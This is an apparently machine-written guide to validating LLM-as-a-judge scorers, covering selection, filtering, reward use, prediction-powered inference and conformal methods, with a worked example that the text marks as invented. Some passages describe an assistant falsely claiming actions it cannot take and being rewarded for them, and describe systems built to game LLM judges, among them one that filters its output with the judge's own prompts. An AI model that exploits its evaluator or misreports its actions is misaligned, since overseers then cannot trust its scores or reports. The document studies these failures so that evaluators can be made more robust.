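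Generalizability theory, a branch of test statistics, splits the error in a score into its sources, such as the rater, the task and the occasion, and projects how much averaging over more raters, tasks or occasions would reduce it. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied it to essay marks. With two tasks and two raters, the coefficient, which is interpreted like a reliability coefficient, was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. By Nunnally's standards, both are high enough for research but too low for an important decision about one student.

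The calculation depends on what the score is meant to distinguish. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats the system as the object of measurement and concludes that only adding judges, not test items, can reduce the error from a judge's bias towards certain systems. In best-of-n selection, the objects are the candidates for one input, so the relevant errors are those that change the order of the candidates.

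### 1. Name the decision

The first step is to write down what the score will decide, because each use needs different evidence.

| Decision | What the scorer must get right | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Select one of several outputs | Which candidate is best for this input | Within-input agreement, ties, recovery, top-choice accuracy |
| Filter outputs | Which side of a cut-off each output belongs on | False-pass rate at each level of difficulty |
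| Reward a policy | The order and spacing of the policy's outputs, including later ones | Both of the above, plus tests under pressure |
| Grade outputs | What a given score means | Calibration |

This example, including its numbers, is invented to show how the steps work. A software company uses an LLM judge to score each answer its customer assistant gives from 0 to 100. When the company compared 12 versions of the assistant, the judge ordered 60 of the 66 pairs of versions as human raters did, a tau of 0.82. Most of its six mistakes involved versions that the raters also found hard to separate. The company decides that the judge is good enough to rank versions.

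It now has two further plans. The assistant could write four answers to each question and send the one the judge scores highest. Later, the judge's score could be the reward in training.

The company sets its requirements before it collects any data, because after seeing the results it could easily justify accepting whatever the judge achieved. Generating four answers costs four times as much as generating one, so the judge's choice among them must beat the assistant's default answer by at least 2 points on the raters' 100-point scale. For the judge to be used as a training reward, people must prefer the trained assistant's answers to the current ones.

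### 2. Fix the whole instrument

A validation applies to a judge with a particular model version, prompt, rubric, scale, sampling settings and threshold. *Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this definition in a report on a feature of Meta's social network Threads that lets users ask for more basketball news or less politics. An LLM judge labels each candidate post as irrelevant, partly relevant or relevant to the request.

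They used human raters to audit the judge at one setting, where only "relevant" posts pass. In another experiment, they counted posts that the same judge scored at least 0.8 on a continuous scale. Because the audit hadn't covered that cut-off, they called the result "judge-qualified yield" rather than presenting it as precision measured by human raters.

The company in the invented case fixes a dated version of the judge model, one prompt and a temperature of 0, so that repeated calls give nearly the same score. It also sets a pass mark of 80 for training and a rule for choosing at random among candidates that tie for first place.

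*Reliability without Validity* recommends some basic checks before any deployment:

- correct agreement for chance
- swap the order of the answers if the judge compares two
- repeat the judgements at least three times with cached responses turned off
- use at least two benchmarks, one about preferences and one about correctness

These checks need few new human labels and can rule out a bad judge early. But because they use public benchmarks, they can't show how well the judge ranks the company's own candidates.

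### 3. Sample candidates from the model that will be used

The candidates should come from the model that will generate them in deployment, with the same prompt and sampling settings. The number of candidates should also be the same as in deployment, because recovery with two candidates is weak evidence of recovery with eight.

The sample must also keep its near-equal candidates. Matheson gives the example of a bathroom scale, which always shows that a brick weighs more than a feather but may be useless for detecting small differences between bricks. Judges are also less accurate when the differences are small. Landesberg found that GPT-5's direct comparisons of pairs it had scored equally were right 66% of the time when the reference labels were close and 94% of the time when they were far apart. A team that adds deliberately bad answers, or drops questions on which the candidates look alike,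 will get a better result than it should.

Inputs should be a random sample of real ones, but if important cases are rare, a team can sample more of them and then give each a smaller weight in the overall averages. Wang and colleagues did this in their audit, drawing 90 posts that the judge had called irrelevant, 120 partly relevant and 90 relevant from a pool in which two thirds were relevant.

The company draws 500 recent customer questions and samples four answers to each from the current assistant. It also includes the assistant's default answer to each question, generated without random sampling, because customers would otherwise receive that answer. This makes 2,500 answers to rate.

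### 4. Get repeated reference judgements

Human ratings contain errors too, so several people should rate at least some of the same answers. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the initial raters all agreed on only 118 of 300 posts, and a seventh rater settled most of the rest.

Suppose the true quality of candidates for one question has a standard deviation of 8 points, and a single rater's error has one of 12. Averaging k raters divides the error variance by k, so the reliability of the average is

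reliability = 8² / (8² + 12²/k)

Questions also differ in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 16 points. If the company pools all the answers, these differences count as real variance and raise the reliability.

| Raters per answer | Candidates for one question | All answers pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 21 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

With three raters, the company could truthfully report a reliability of 0.87, but the reliability for ordering the candidates is 0.57. Raising that to 0.90 would take 21 raters. A validation study doesn't need an accurate rating of every candidate, because its result is an average over 500 questions, in which random rating errors largely cancel.

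They do lower the measured agreement, however. By a standard formula that Matheson gives, unreliable measurements shrink a correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of references)

A perfect scorer could reach a within-input correlation of only √0.57 ≈ 0.76 with these ratings. A team can divide the scorer's observed correlation by 0.76 to estimate its correlation with error-free ratings. The team shouldn't also correct for the scorer's own unreliability, because the scorer will be just as unreliable in use.

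The type of error to estimate from repeated ratings depends on how the scores will be used. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on LLM ratings, distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of responses, from absolute error, which also includes shifts in all scores together. A rater who takes 10 points off every score doesn't affect a study of selection if the same rater marks all the candidates for a question, but would invalidate a study of a cut-off at 80.

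Raters sometimes disagree for good reasons. One may want a short answer and another every step spelled out, and averaging more raters won't show which is correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates real differences of interpretation from inattention and from disagreement caused by making raters choose one option when they find several reasonable.

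Requiring raters to choose one label when more than one is reasonable can make a good judge look bad. Suppose that people and the judge both think "helpful" and "unhelpful" are defensible labels for an answer. If they must choose one, people choose "helpful" 80% of the time and the judge chooses it 20% of the time. They seem to disagree strongly, although they hold the same view. Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters for every label they consider reasonable, and call these labels a response set.

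In a test of five commercial LLMs that judged the toxicity of text, common validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected after accounting for disagreement among raters about how to read the criterion. The size of the loss is specific to toxicity, where such disagreement is common, but the problem would arise with any criterion that raters read differently.

A team still has to turn the ratings into a decision. For a toxicity filter, Guerdan and colleagues count an output as toxic if at least a chosen share of raters would call it toxic, and then check whether the judge makes the same decision. That share is a policy choice and can't be determined by statistics. The company in the example averages the marks for style and completeness but treats an answer as bad if two of three raters find a harmful instruction in it. It keeps the individual ratings so it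 can later check whether the judge works less well for customers who want short answers than for the rest.

### 5. Report the figures that match the decision

The raters are done, and the company scores the same answers with its judge. For selection, it gets these results:

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.56 | |
| Within-input correlation | 0.26 | |
| Pairs of candidates with tied scores | 31% | |
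| Top-choice accuracy (25% by chance) | 33% | 29% to 37% |
| Recovery | 23% | 16% to 30% |
| Gain over the average candidate | 2.5 points | 1.7 to 3.3 |
| Gain over the default answer | 0.5 points | −0.8 to 1.8 |

The judge does better than random choice, but it fails for selection because even the upper estimate of its gain over the default answer is below the required 2 points.

Top-choice accuracy is how often the judge picks the best candidate. It counts a narrow miss as a full failure, so recovery is usually more useful. The other measures are still needed to help explain a bad result. Many ties would suggest a finer scale or repeated scoring, while few ties and a low correlation would mean the judge can't detect the differences between candidates. A team also can't infer recovery from the correlation alone. In two of Landesberg's smaller tests, the within-input correlation was about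 0.3 in both, but recovery was 30% in one and 2% in the other.

**Number of inputs.** With 5,000 inputs, Landesberg's interval for recovery extended about 2.2 points either side. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, so 500 inputs should give roughly 2.2 × √10 = 7 points either side. When Landesberg estimated recovery from labels for only about 490 of the prompts, plus GPT-5's scores on the others, the interval was 17.3% to 29.1%, or about 6 points either side.

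The company would need 2,000 inputs to halve its interval. Adding candidates for the same 500 questions would help less, because answers to the same question tend to share errors. For the same reason, a team that estimates the interval by resampling should resample inputs together with all their candidates.

Adding more inputs is often more useful than adding more raters. The company could have used the same number of ratings to cover 1,500 questions with one rater each. This would have narrowed its interval for the gain over the average candidate from ±0.8 points to ±0.6. But with one rater per answer, it couldn't have measured the raters' reliability. A sensible compromise is to collect one rating for most answers and several for a random subset.

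**Correcting for the raters' errors.** Noisy ratings exaggerate the gain from perfect selection, which makes recovery look too low, because the highest-rated candidate has often just been rated too generously. In the example, choosing by the ratings seems to gain 10.9 points over the average candidate, but choosing the truly best candidate would gain only about 8.2. The judge's recovery is therefore nearer 2.5/8.2 = 30%. The judge's 2.5-point gain needs no correction, because rating errors are no more likely to raise the scores of its picks than to lower them. This makes the gain in points over the default answer the safest basis for a decision.

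A pilot can show which parts of the judge's error could be removed with more computing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses generalizability theory to project the error of designs with more items, prompt wordings or repeated runs, all of which draw on the same budget of model calls. It treats the projections as a diagnosis, not a rule, because they depend on the prompts and judges in the pilot.

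Suppose a pilot suggests that 15% of the judge's error variance within a question changes from run to run, 15% changes with the wording of the prompt, and 70% is specific to the judge model. The normal model of best-of-n selection then predicts these gains:

| Judging method | Calls per answer | Gain over the average candidate |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 2.5 |
| Average of five runs | 5 | 2.6 |
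| Five runs of each of three prompts | 15 | 2.8 |
| One call to each of three models | 3 | 4.0 |

The default answer is 2 points better than the average candidate, so the company needs a gain of 4. Running the same judge 15 times would fall far short of that. Using three different models as judges would just reach it if their errors were independent. But judges often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller, and the company keeps sending the default answer.

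**Filtering and reward.** Here the question is how many bad answers the judge passes, and on which questions. The company groups its questions by how well an earlier version of the assistant had answered them, so that the grouping doesn't depend on the candidates under test. It gets these results at the pass mark of 80:

| Questions | Good answers | Bad answers | False-pass rate | Passing answers that are good |
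|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 easy | 720 | 80 | 20% | 98% |
| 200 medium | 440 | 360 | 22% | 83% |
| 100 hard | 40 | 360 | 30% | 22% |
| All | 1,200 | 800 | 25% | 84% |

Most passing answers are good overall, but almost four in five passing answers to hard questions are bad, and reporting only the last row would hide this. The judge doesn't pass bad answers at a much higher rate on hard questions, but bad answers are far more common there. The same happens with weak code tests on hard tasks.

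The company could use the judge to select training examples for easy questions, but it's unclear whether the judge would work as a reward. On hard questions, it passes 75% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones. That would be enough for learning if its errors were random, but the company doesn't yet know whether they are.

These figures have uncertainty too. The 30% is based on 360 bad answers to only 100 questions, and its interval extends 5 to 9 points either side, depending on how similar the judge's errors are within a question. Wang and colleagues' audit gives a real example of the precision to expect. They found that 94.4% of the posts their judge labeled relevant were relevant, with an interval from 88.8% to 98.9%. This estimate used only the 90 posts they had drawn from that group.

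**Absolute grades.** If users will see the scores, or if a score of 80 triggers some action, the company should compare scores with ratings at several levels of the scale. In the example, answers the judge scores from 80 to 89 have an average rating of 79 on easy questions and 48 on hard ones. No single conversion table can correct this, because the same score corresponds to different ratings depending on the question's difficulty.

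When grades are categories, plain agreement can make a judge look better than it is. *Reliability without Validity* found that 85% agreement with experts on MT-Bench corresponds to a chance-corrected kappa of about 0.48. Agreement also counts all mistakes equally. If wrongly grading an output "safe" is worse than wrongly grading it "unsafe", a team should report the two error rates separately.

### 6. Test under pressure

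Testing with four ordinary candidates reveals little about what happens when selection becomes stronger. The company can test this with fairly few ratings by raising n, the number of candidates. It takes 100 of its questions, generates 64 answers to each, and has the judge choose first among 16 of them and then among all 64. Three raters rate only the chosen answers, which takes 600 ratings instead of the 19,200 needed to rate every candidate.

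If the normal model held, the gain would rise from 2.5 points with four candidates to 4.3 with 16 and 5.7 with 64. The company measures 4.0 with 16 and 3.8 with 64, each with an interval of about 2 points either side. 100 questions aren't enough to tell whether the gain is still rising, has levelled off or has begun to fall.

The next test checks for errors that the policy can already make. The company reads the 203 bad answers that the judge passed. In 41 of them, the assistant claims to have done something it has no power to do, such as resetting the customer's account. Across all 2,000 candidates, 56 make such a claim, so the judge passes most of them. With 256 answers per training step, it would reward about five of these claims per step, which is what Lyu and colleagues call their exposure.

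An audit like this should concentrate on hard inputs, where Lyu and colleagues saw all the exploitation. It doesn't need to be large. They sampled 16 answers to each of 250 problems, about 5% of what one of their training runs generated, and found every trick that later became dominant. But they had planted those tricks, so finding rarer, naturally occurring ones might take a larger sample.

Finally, the company runs a short pilot of 100 training steps. The judge's average score rises from 71 to 79. In 200 blind comparisons, raters prefer the new answers 104 times, or 52%, with an interval from 45% to 59%. False claims about completed actions appear in 15 of 400 answers, up from 11, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The reward may be useless, slightly harmful or quite good, so the company leaves the decision open. About 1,100 comparisons would narrow the interval to 3 percentage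 points on either side.

### 7. Evaluate with something independent

The rise from 71 to 79 isn't evidence of improvement, because the training aimed at that score. A related judge is little better, because it may share the first one's errors, as related translation metrics do. The company therefore relies on people to judge the answers without knowing which version wrote them.

They also shouldn't work from the judge's rubric, or they will miss whatever it leaves out. The company asks them which answer they would rather receive, and separately checks whether the answer solved the customer's problem. It needs the second check because people can share a judge's biases. If a confident tone impresses both the raters and the judge, adding more raters will only make the mistake look more certain.

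The test questions also need to be independent of the judge's design. If the company uses what it learned from the 500 questions to rewrite the judge's prompt so that it rejects false claims about completed actions, the new prompt will tend to perform better on those questions than on others. The company therefore needs fresh questions for the final test. It could have held back half of the original 500 from the start, but the interval for recovery would then have been 10 points either side.

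### 8. Decide when to stop and when to validate again

Every validation eventually goes out of date, even if nobody knows in advance when. Providers sometimes update a hosted model without announcing it, so *Reliability without Validity*, which tested its 21 judges within five weeks in March and April 2026, describes its results as a snapshot. Uses also change, and Kane notes that the evidence needed for validation changes with them.

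The company has the judge rescore the same 200 stored answers every week, which can reveal a silent update to the judge. It investigates if the scores or orderings change more than they did between repeated runs during validation. This test can't detect changes in the customers' questions or the assistant's answers, so the company also sends a few dozen new answers to the raters each month.

Some changes call for repeating steps 3 to 5 in full:

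- a new judge model, prompt or pass mark
- a new version of the assistant that writes the candidates
- a new type of customer or question
- a different decision based on the same scores

For training, the company needs a stopping rule that doesn't depend on the judge. Every 50 steps, raters compare 200 answers from the new checkpoint with answers from the best earlier one. If they prefer the new answers fewer than 90 times, training stops. When the two checkpoints are equally good, this rule stops the run by mistake about 7% of the time. When people prefer the new checkpoint only 40% of the time, it stops the run in about 91% of cases. The comparison is always with the best earlier checkpoint because comparing with the most recent one could miss a slow decline.

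### Objections

**The study takes too much work.** The main study in the example needs 7,500 ratings. At two minutes each, that is 250 hours, and many teams will never do it. With a smaller study, the company could still answer the main question about selection, which is whether it beats the default by enough. If raters see only the default answer and the judge's choice, 500 questions need 3,000 ratings, or 100 hours. The company would not learn how much a better judge could gain or why this one fell short.

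Even that may be excessive for a minor feature that the company can quickly turn off, but a filter that will shape a model for years, or a reward for an expensive training run, deserves more validation. It also makes sense to do the easiest steps first, since a judge that ties on most pairs or changes its verdict when the answers swap places can be ruled out before anyone rates any outputs.

Using a stronger LLM in place of people to save money can be reasonable if the team has checked that LLM against people on the same kind of candidates. Otherwise, the study measures agreement between two models, and a mistake they share counts as a success.

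The objection that thresholds are arbitrary is right about thresholds copied from other studies. Requiring a kappa above 0.5 would accept one of the 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* on MT-Bench, 13 on JudgeBench and all 21 on RewardBench. Landesberg suggests that selection becomes worthwhile at a within-input correlation of about 0.4, but that figure comes from one dataset with four candidates per prompt.

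A requirement stated in terms of the decision transfers better to other datasets. To set a requirement such as "at least 2 points better than the default answer", the company must still judge what customers notice and what four answers cost, but it can defend the requirement without assuming that its data resemble anyone else's.

The reference ratings are imperfect, and repeated ratings reduce only random errors. If all the raters overlook the same technical mistake, a judge that catches it will be marked wrong. A team can estimate how much this affects the results by having a specialist examine perhaps 50 answers on which the judge and the raters strongly disagree. If the specialist often agrees with the judge, the team should improve its references before drawing conclusions about the judge.

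The most serious objection is that the policy will change, which matters far more when the judge's scores are used as rewards than when they are used to select among candidates. With selection, a sample of the assistant's answers remains representative until the company changes the assistant. Training changes the answers at every step, so a validation done on the first version gradually stops applying to the answers the judge has to score.

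The company can measure some of the drift by sampling new answers to 100 questions at each checkpoint and recalculating the false-pass rate, calculating it separately for hard questions. This would show whether the judge was becoming too lenient with the current policy, but not how it will treat answers that the policy hasn't begun to write. The company can therefore approve a reward only for the next stretch of training.

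## What a scorer that fails per output can still be used for

A judge that fails this validation may still be useful for jobs that don't depend on every verdict being right, such as estimating an average. For example, *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that manual inspection found 61% of a set of code samples secure. The security scanner Semgrep classified 60% as secure, although only 65% of its reports matched the human labels. Another scanner, CodeQL, matched those labels almost as often (61%) but classified 80% of the samples as secure. The scanners' results alone don't show which average is accurate, so a team needs some human labels before it can use either.

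### Correcting an average with human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a scorer's marks on many outputs with human marks on a few. The human marks show how far the scorer's average is off, and the method subtracts that error. The estimate is

H + λ(J_rest − J_checked)

where H is the human average on the checked outputs, J_checked is the judge's average on the same outputs, and J_rest is its average on the outputs nobody checked. The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge.

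Suppose the company with the customer assistant wants to know what share of a new version's answers are good. Its judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers. People check another 400, chosen at random, and find 60% of them good. The judge passes 72% of those 400, which is 12 points too many. With λ = 1, the estimate is 60 + (70 − 72) = 58%.

If the judge is noisy, a smaller λ gives a more precise result. The best λ is the covariance of the human and judge marks, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's marks, where n is the number of checked outputs and N the number of unchecked ones. If the judge and the people agree on 76% of the 400 checked answers, the best λ is about 0.51.

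| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70% | 69% to 71% |
| People alone | 60% | 55% to 65% |
| PPI, λ = 1 | 58% | 53% to 63% |
| PPI, best λ | 59% | 55% to 63% |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is centred on the wrong number. PPI removes the bias even though the judge is wrong on 24% of individual answers. PPI is only slightly more precise than human labels alone, equivalent to the company collecting about 520 labels instead of 400.

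PPI requires a random sample of human labels. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on PPI for AI evaluation assumes that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier results. A team that keeps asking people to label the comparisons that look closest needs a version of PPI designed for labels chosen that way.

### How few labels a judge saves

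Prediction-powered inference (PPI) can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), no matter how many outputs the judge marks. Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human marks on the outputs of the system being evaluated.

| ρ | Each human label is worth at most |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 labels |
| 0.5 | 1.3 labels |
| 0.7 | 2.0 labels |
| 0.9 | 5.3 labels |

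Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that for pass-or-fail marks no other unbiased method can do better with the same data. They also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates, so such a judge can at most halve the number of labels needed for the same precision.

For example, a model might fail on 10% of questions, and a judge might catch every failure but also reject an equal number of good answers. The judge would agree with the true labels 90% of the time, yet half of its rejections would be wrong. Its ρ² would be 0.44, so each label would be worth at most 1.8 labels used without the judge.

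High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will save any labels. A judge that ignored the answers and passed a random 90% of them would agree with the true labels 82% of the time and get the average exactly right. But the company would still have to check that average, which would take as many labels as measuring quality directly.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the factor exceeded two only when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, it approached two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat. The judges are from 2024, but the proof applies to any judge that is no better than the model it evaluates. Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong judge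 evaluates a cheap model.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb based on simulations. A judge is worth using for PPI if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The company's judge, at 0.24, is barely worth using. Arawjo's software also does not report results from fewer than 15 human labels.

Arawjo warns against skipping the correction even when a judge agrees well with people. In the simulations, significance tests on raw judge scores gave false positives, and for many agreement measures the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is likely because a very consistent judge has little random error, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

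### Checking the correction for each system

A team that compares many systems would like to measure the judge's bias once and apply the same correction to all of them. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) test whether this is safe. They first use a small labelled sample to learn a conversion from judge scores to true quality, with answer length as an optional second input. For each further system, they then label 50 to 200 outputs and check whether the average difference between true and predicted quality is zero. If it isn't, the team either learns a new conversion for that system or doesn't report its average quality.

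The method was tested on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five systems, one of which gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5 supplied the reference labels in place of people. The 95% intervals from raw judge scores never contained the true average. After calibration, about 95% of the intervals did when they accounted for the uncertainty in the calibration itself. The test also flagged the unhelpful system, for which the calibrated scores overestimated quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

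Rankings improved much less because they were already good. Raw scores ordered 90.9% of system pairs correctly, and calibration with length raised this to 94.4%. The method is most useful to a team that needs to know how good a system is, not just which one is best. Since GPT-5 was the reference, the experiment doesn't show how well the calibrated scores would match human opinion.

A system can pass the test and still have many wrong scores. If the judge overrates easy answers by 5 points and underrates an equal number of hard ones by 5, the average error is zero. The test can also miss small biases, since with 100 labels and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the differences, its margin is about 0.04 either side.

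A correction that improves averages can make selection worse. Adjusting for length helped Landesberg and Narayan rank systems. But *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) applied a length correction to picking the top two of seven answers and found a smaller share of the right answers, 0.52 compared with 0.58 without the correction. The reference ranking in that dataset favoured longer, more detailed answers, so the correction removed useful information.

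### Sending doubtful outputs to people

A judge that is unreliable overall may be reliable on the outputs where it is most confident. A team can then act on those verdicts and send the rest to people. Coverage is the share of outputs on which the team acts without asking a person. In this invented example, labelled data show how accuracy changes with the judge's confidence:

| Judge's confidence | Share of outputs | Errors in this group | Coverage if the team stops here | Errors among all accepted verdicts |
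|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 30% | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| 85–95% | 30% | 12% | 60% | 8% |
| 70–85% | 25% | 28% | 85% | 14% |
| Below 70% | 15% | 44% | 100% | 18% |

If the team can accept an 8% error rate, it saves 60% of the human work. But the 8% is an estimate, and with 500 labelled outputs, 300 of them above the cut-off, the confidence interval would run from about 5% to 11%. The team should also measure the error rate on labels that it didn't use to choose the cut-off.

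All of this works only if the judge's confidence tracks its accuracy, and its stated confidence may not. When Landesberg used the gap between GPT-5's top two marks to choose which prompts to refer, the method did hardly better than choosing at random. If the error rate in the table were 18% in every row, referring the least confident cases would leave the error rate among accepted verdicts unchanged.

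Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge's abstentions can also distort a comparison between systems if they are related to how well a system performs. If the judge skips most of a strong system's difficult answers but scores a weak system's difficult ones, the two averages no longer cover comparable work.

**What conformal methods guarantee.** Conformal prediction turns a judge's probabilities into a set of possible verdicts, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. For a pass-or-fail judge and a target of 90%, it works like this:

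1. Collect labelled outputs, say 199 of them.
2. For each one, compute 1 minus the probability that the judge gave to the correct verdict.
3. Sort these values and take the 180th smallest, which is 90% of 199 + 1.
4. For a new output, keep every verdict for which 1 minus the judge's probability is no larger than that value.

Suppose the value is 0.75, so a verdict stays in the set if the judge gives it a probability of at least 0.25. If the judge gives an answer 0.85 for "good" and 0.15 for "bad", only "good" stays, and the team acts on it. If the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30, both verdicts stay, and a person decides.

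The guarantee holds even if the judge's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor judge leaves more cases undecided. But the new outputs must come from the same source as the labelled ones, and the 90% is an average over all of them, not the chance that the verdict on one particular answer is right. For example, the verdicts could be right 95% of the time on the easy four fifths of questions and 70% of the time on the hard fifth.

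Even if 90% of the verdict sets are guaranteed to contain the right verdict, more than 10% of the verdicts the team acts on can be wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 outputs, 600 get one verdict and 400 get both, and the team acts only on the 600. A set with both verdicts always contains the right one, so all the errors fall among the 600. The guarantee allows 100 errors, so up to 17% of the verdicts the team acts on could be wrong. A team that cares about this error rate has to control it directly.

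Best-of-n selection also breaks the guarantee, because the highest-scoring candidate is more likely than the others to have been scored too high. To know whether to trust the winner, a team needs labels on past winners. Labels from an earlier training checkpoint also don't support the guarantee for later ones.

### Rejecting clear failures

A scorer needs less precision to recognise a terrible answer than to choose between two decent ones. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 recovered little of the possible gain from choosing among serious answers, but it almost always put them above a deliberately bad one. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a similar limit in ELITR-Bench, a test of questions about meetings, where GPT-4 marked answers from 1 to 10. Comparison with human scores showed that the marks separated only three levels of quality (1–2, 3–5 and 6–10), so a 9 was not reliably better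 than a 6, but a 2 could still be a good reason to reject an answer.

Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers are clear failures, and a judge rejects 90% of these and 3% of the others. Out of 1,000 answers, it rejects 90 failures and 27 acceptable answers. Only 10 of the remaining 883 are failures, or about 1%. A team can keep the default answer when it passes and generate another only when it doesn't, which avoids using the judge to rank acceptable answers.

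The benefit depends on how common failures are. If only 1% of answers are failures, the same judge rejects 9 of them and about 30 acceptable answers, so three quarters of its rejections are mistakes. On hard questions, many answers that pass are still failures, as with weak code tests, so after a few rejections it is safer to hand the question to a person than to keep sampling.

### Combining scorers

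Averaging several judges removes the errors they make independently and keeps the ones they share. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors correlate at c, the error of the average of k judges has variance

σ² × (c + (1 − c)/k)

The second part shrinks as the team adds judges, but the first part stays. With errors of 20 points per judge, the typical error of the average is

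| Judges | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 14.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 14.2 |

Combining ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 reduces error less than combining two independent judges. Han and Kim found that three judges' disagreements with voters overlapped, which suggests that correlations like this are realistic, though unusual votes may explain some of the overlap.

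In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose the judges separately for each output. For each of ten LLMs, they trained a small model to predict whether that LLM's mark would be close to an expert's, using features of the text such as length, topic and reading difficulty. They then averaged the marks of the LLMs predicted to be most reliable, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. They report that, on summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents, this jury agreed with people better than any single judge or fixed jury did.

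Li and colleagues varied the jury's size in two tasks, and in both, agreement peaked at about five to eight judges and then fell slightly. Under the formula for equally good judges, agreement would not fall, so the last judges added were probably worse than the rest. Li and colleagues tuned the jury on agreement across outputs from several datasets at once, so some of its advantage may again come from recognising which inputs or datasets have better outputs.

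A jury also doesn't replace human labels. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, researchers combine several judges, validate them on held-out data, have two people rate a random subset, and still get a false result that looks highly significant. PPI would treat the jury's average as another biased score and correct it with the human ratings the researchers already have.

### When systems adopt the judge

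The uses so far assume that the judge can still rank systems. It can lose that ability when developers build it into the systems it ranks. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, describes how this happens in information retrieval. Researchers show that a judge ranks existing systems as people do. Developers then find that the judge can also improve their systems, for example by reordering search results, and many adopt it. The judge is now scoring systems already optimised for its judgments, and the earlier validation included no such systems.

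The main experiment is in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024), which uses data from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. In TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds documents and writes an answer from them, an LLM judge called UMBRELA graded each retrieved passage for relevance. The ranking of 75 retrieval systems based on these grades had a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking. The tau was about 0.84 among the best 60 systems and 0.51 among the best 20.

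Clarke and Dietz then used UMBRELA's grades to reorder every system's results. This consistently improved the systems by human assessment, so a developer has good reason to do it. But when UMBRELA also graded the reordered results, its tau with the human ranking of the top 60 fell to 0.63. Among the top five, tau was −0.40, which means UMBRELA ordered seven of the ten pairs wrongly. UMBRELA's grades scored twelve systems above 0.95 out of 1 for ranking quality, while human assessors' grades scored the same systems between 0.68 and 0.72.

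The inflated scores are the strongest part of this evidence. The lower tau is harder to interpret, because reordering every system's results with the same grades also makes the systems more alike, and similar systems are harder to rank. The evidence comes from only five systems and 27 queries judged by people. The simulation is also an extreme case, in which every system reorders its results with exactly the grades later used to evaluate it.

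Averaging doesn't help when a system selects its outputs by judge score. In the normal model of best-of-n selection, suppose the candidates' quality has a standard deviation of 10 points and the judge's error has one of 20. A system that keeps the highest-scoring of four candidates raises its average judge score by 23 points but its true quality by only 4.6. The other 18.4 points are errors in the system's favour, which no longer average zero because the system selected outputs for having them. If the ranking uses the same scores, testing on more inputs doesn't remove the inflation.

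A system can score higher with an LLM judge even without using that judge's exact grades. One team in the 2024 track deliberately built a system around GPT-4o's relevance judgements, using a different prompt from UMBRELA's. The system came fifth by automatic assessment and 28th by human assessment. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which describes the same reordering experiment, concludes that LLM evaluators are valid on systems that don't use LLM evaluators.

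Balog and colleagues found a related bias when they compared LLM-based search rankers with "oracle" rankings made from human relevance labels. On data from 2019, the perfect oracle scored 0.892 by the human labels and the best LLM ranker scored 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the order reversed, and the oracle scored 0.864 and the LLM ranker 0.947. Part of the difference between the human and Gemini results may arise because the oracle was built and scored with the same human labels. A second, independent set of human labels would show how much.

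Systems that write full reports can exploit a judge in the same way. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, built a report-writing system that ran the judge's own prompts on each sentence and discarded those that failed. When they also gave it the human-written list of facts that the judge checks for, simulating a leak, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. They also entered versions of the system in TREC 2025. In one track, where an LLM checked whether citations supported the text, filtering raised the score from 0.83 to 0.99, and all their filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another track, where people checked, their versions scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tracks had different tasks, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but the LLM's scores no longer separated the filtered versions.

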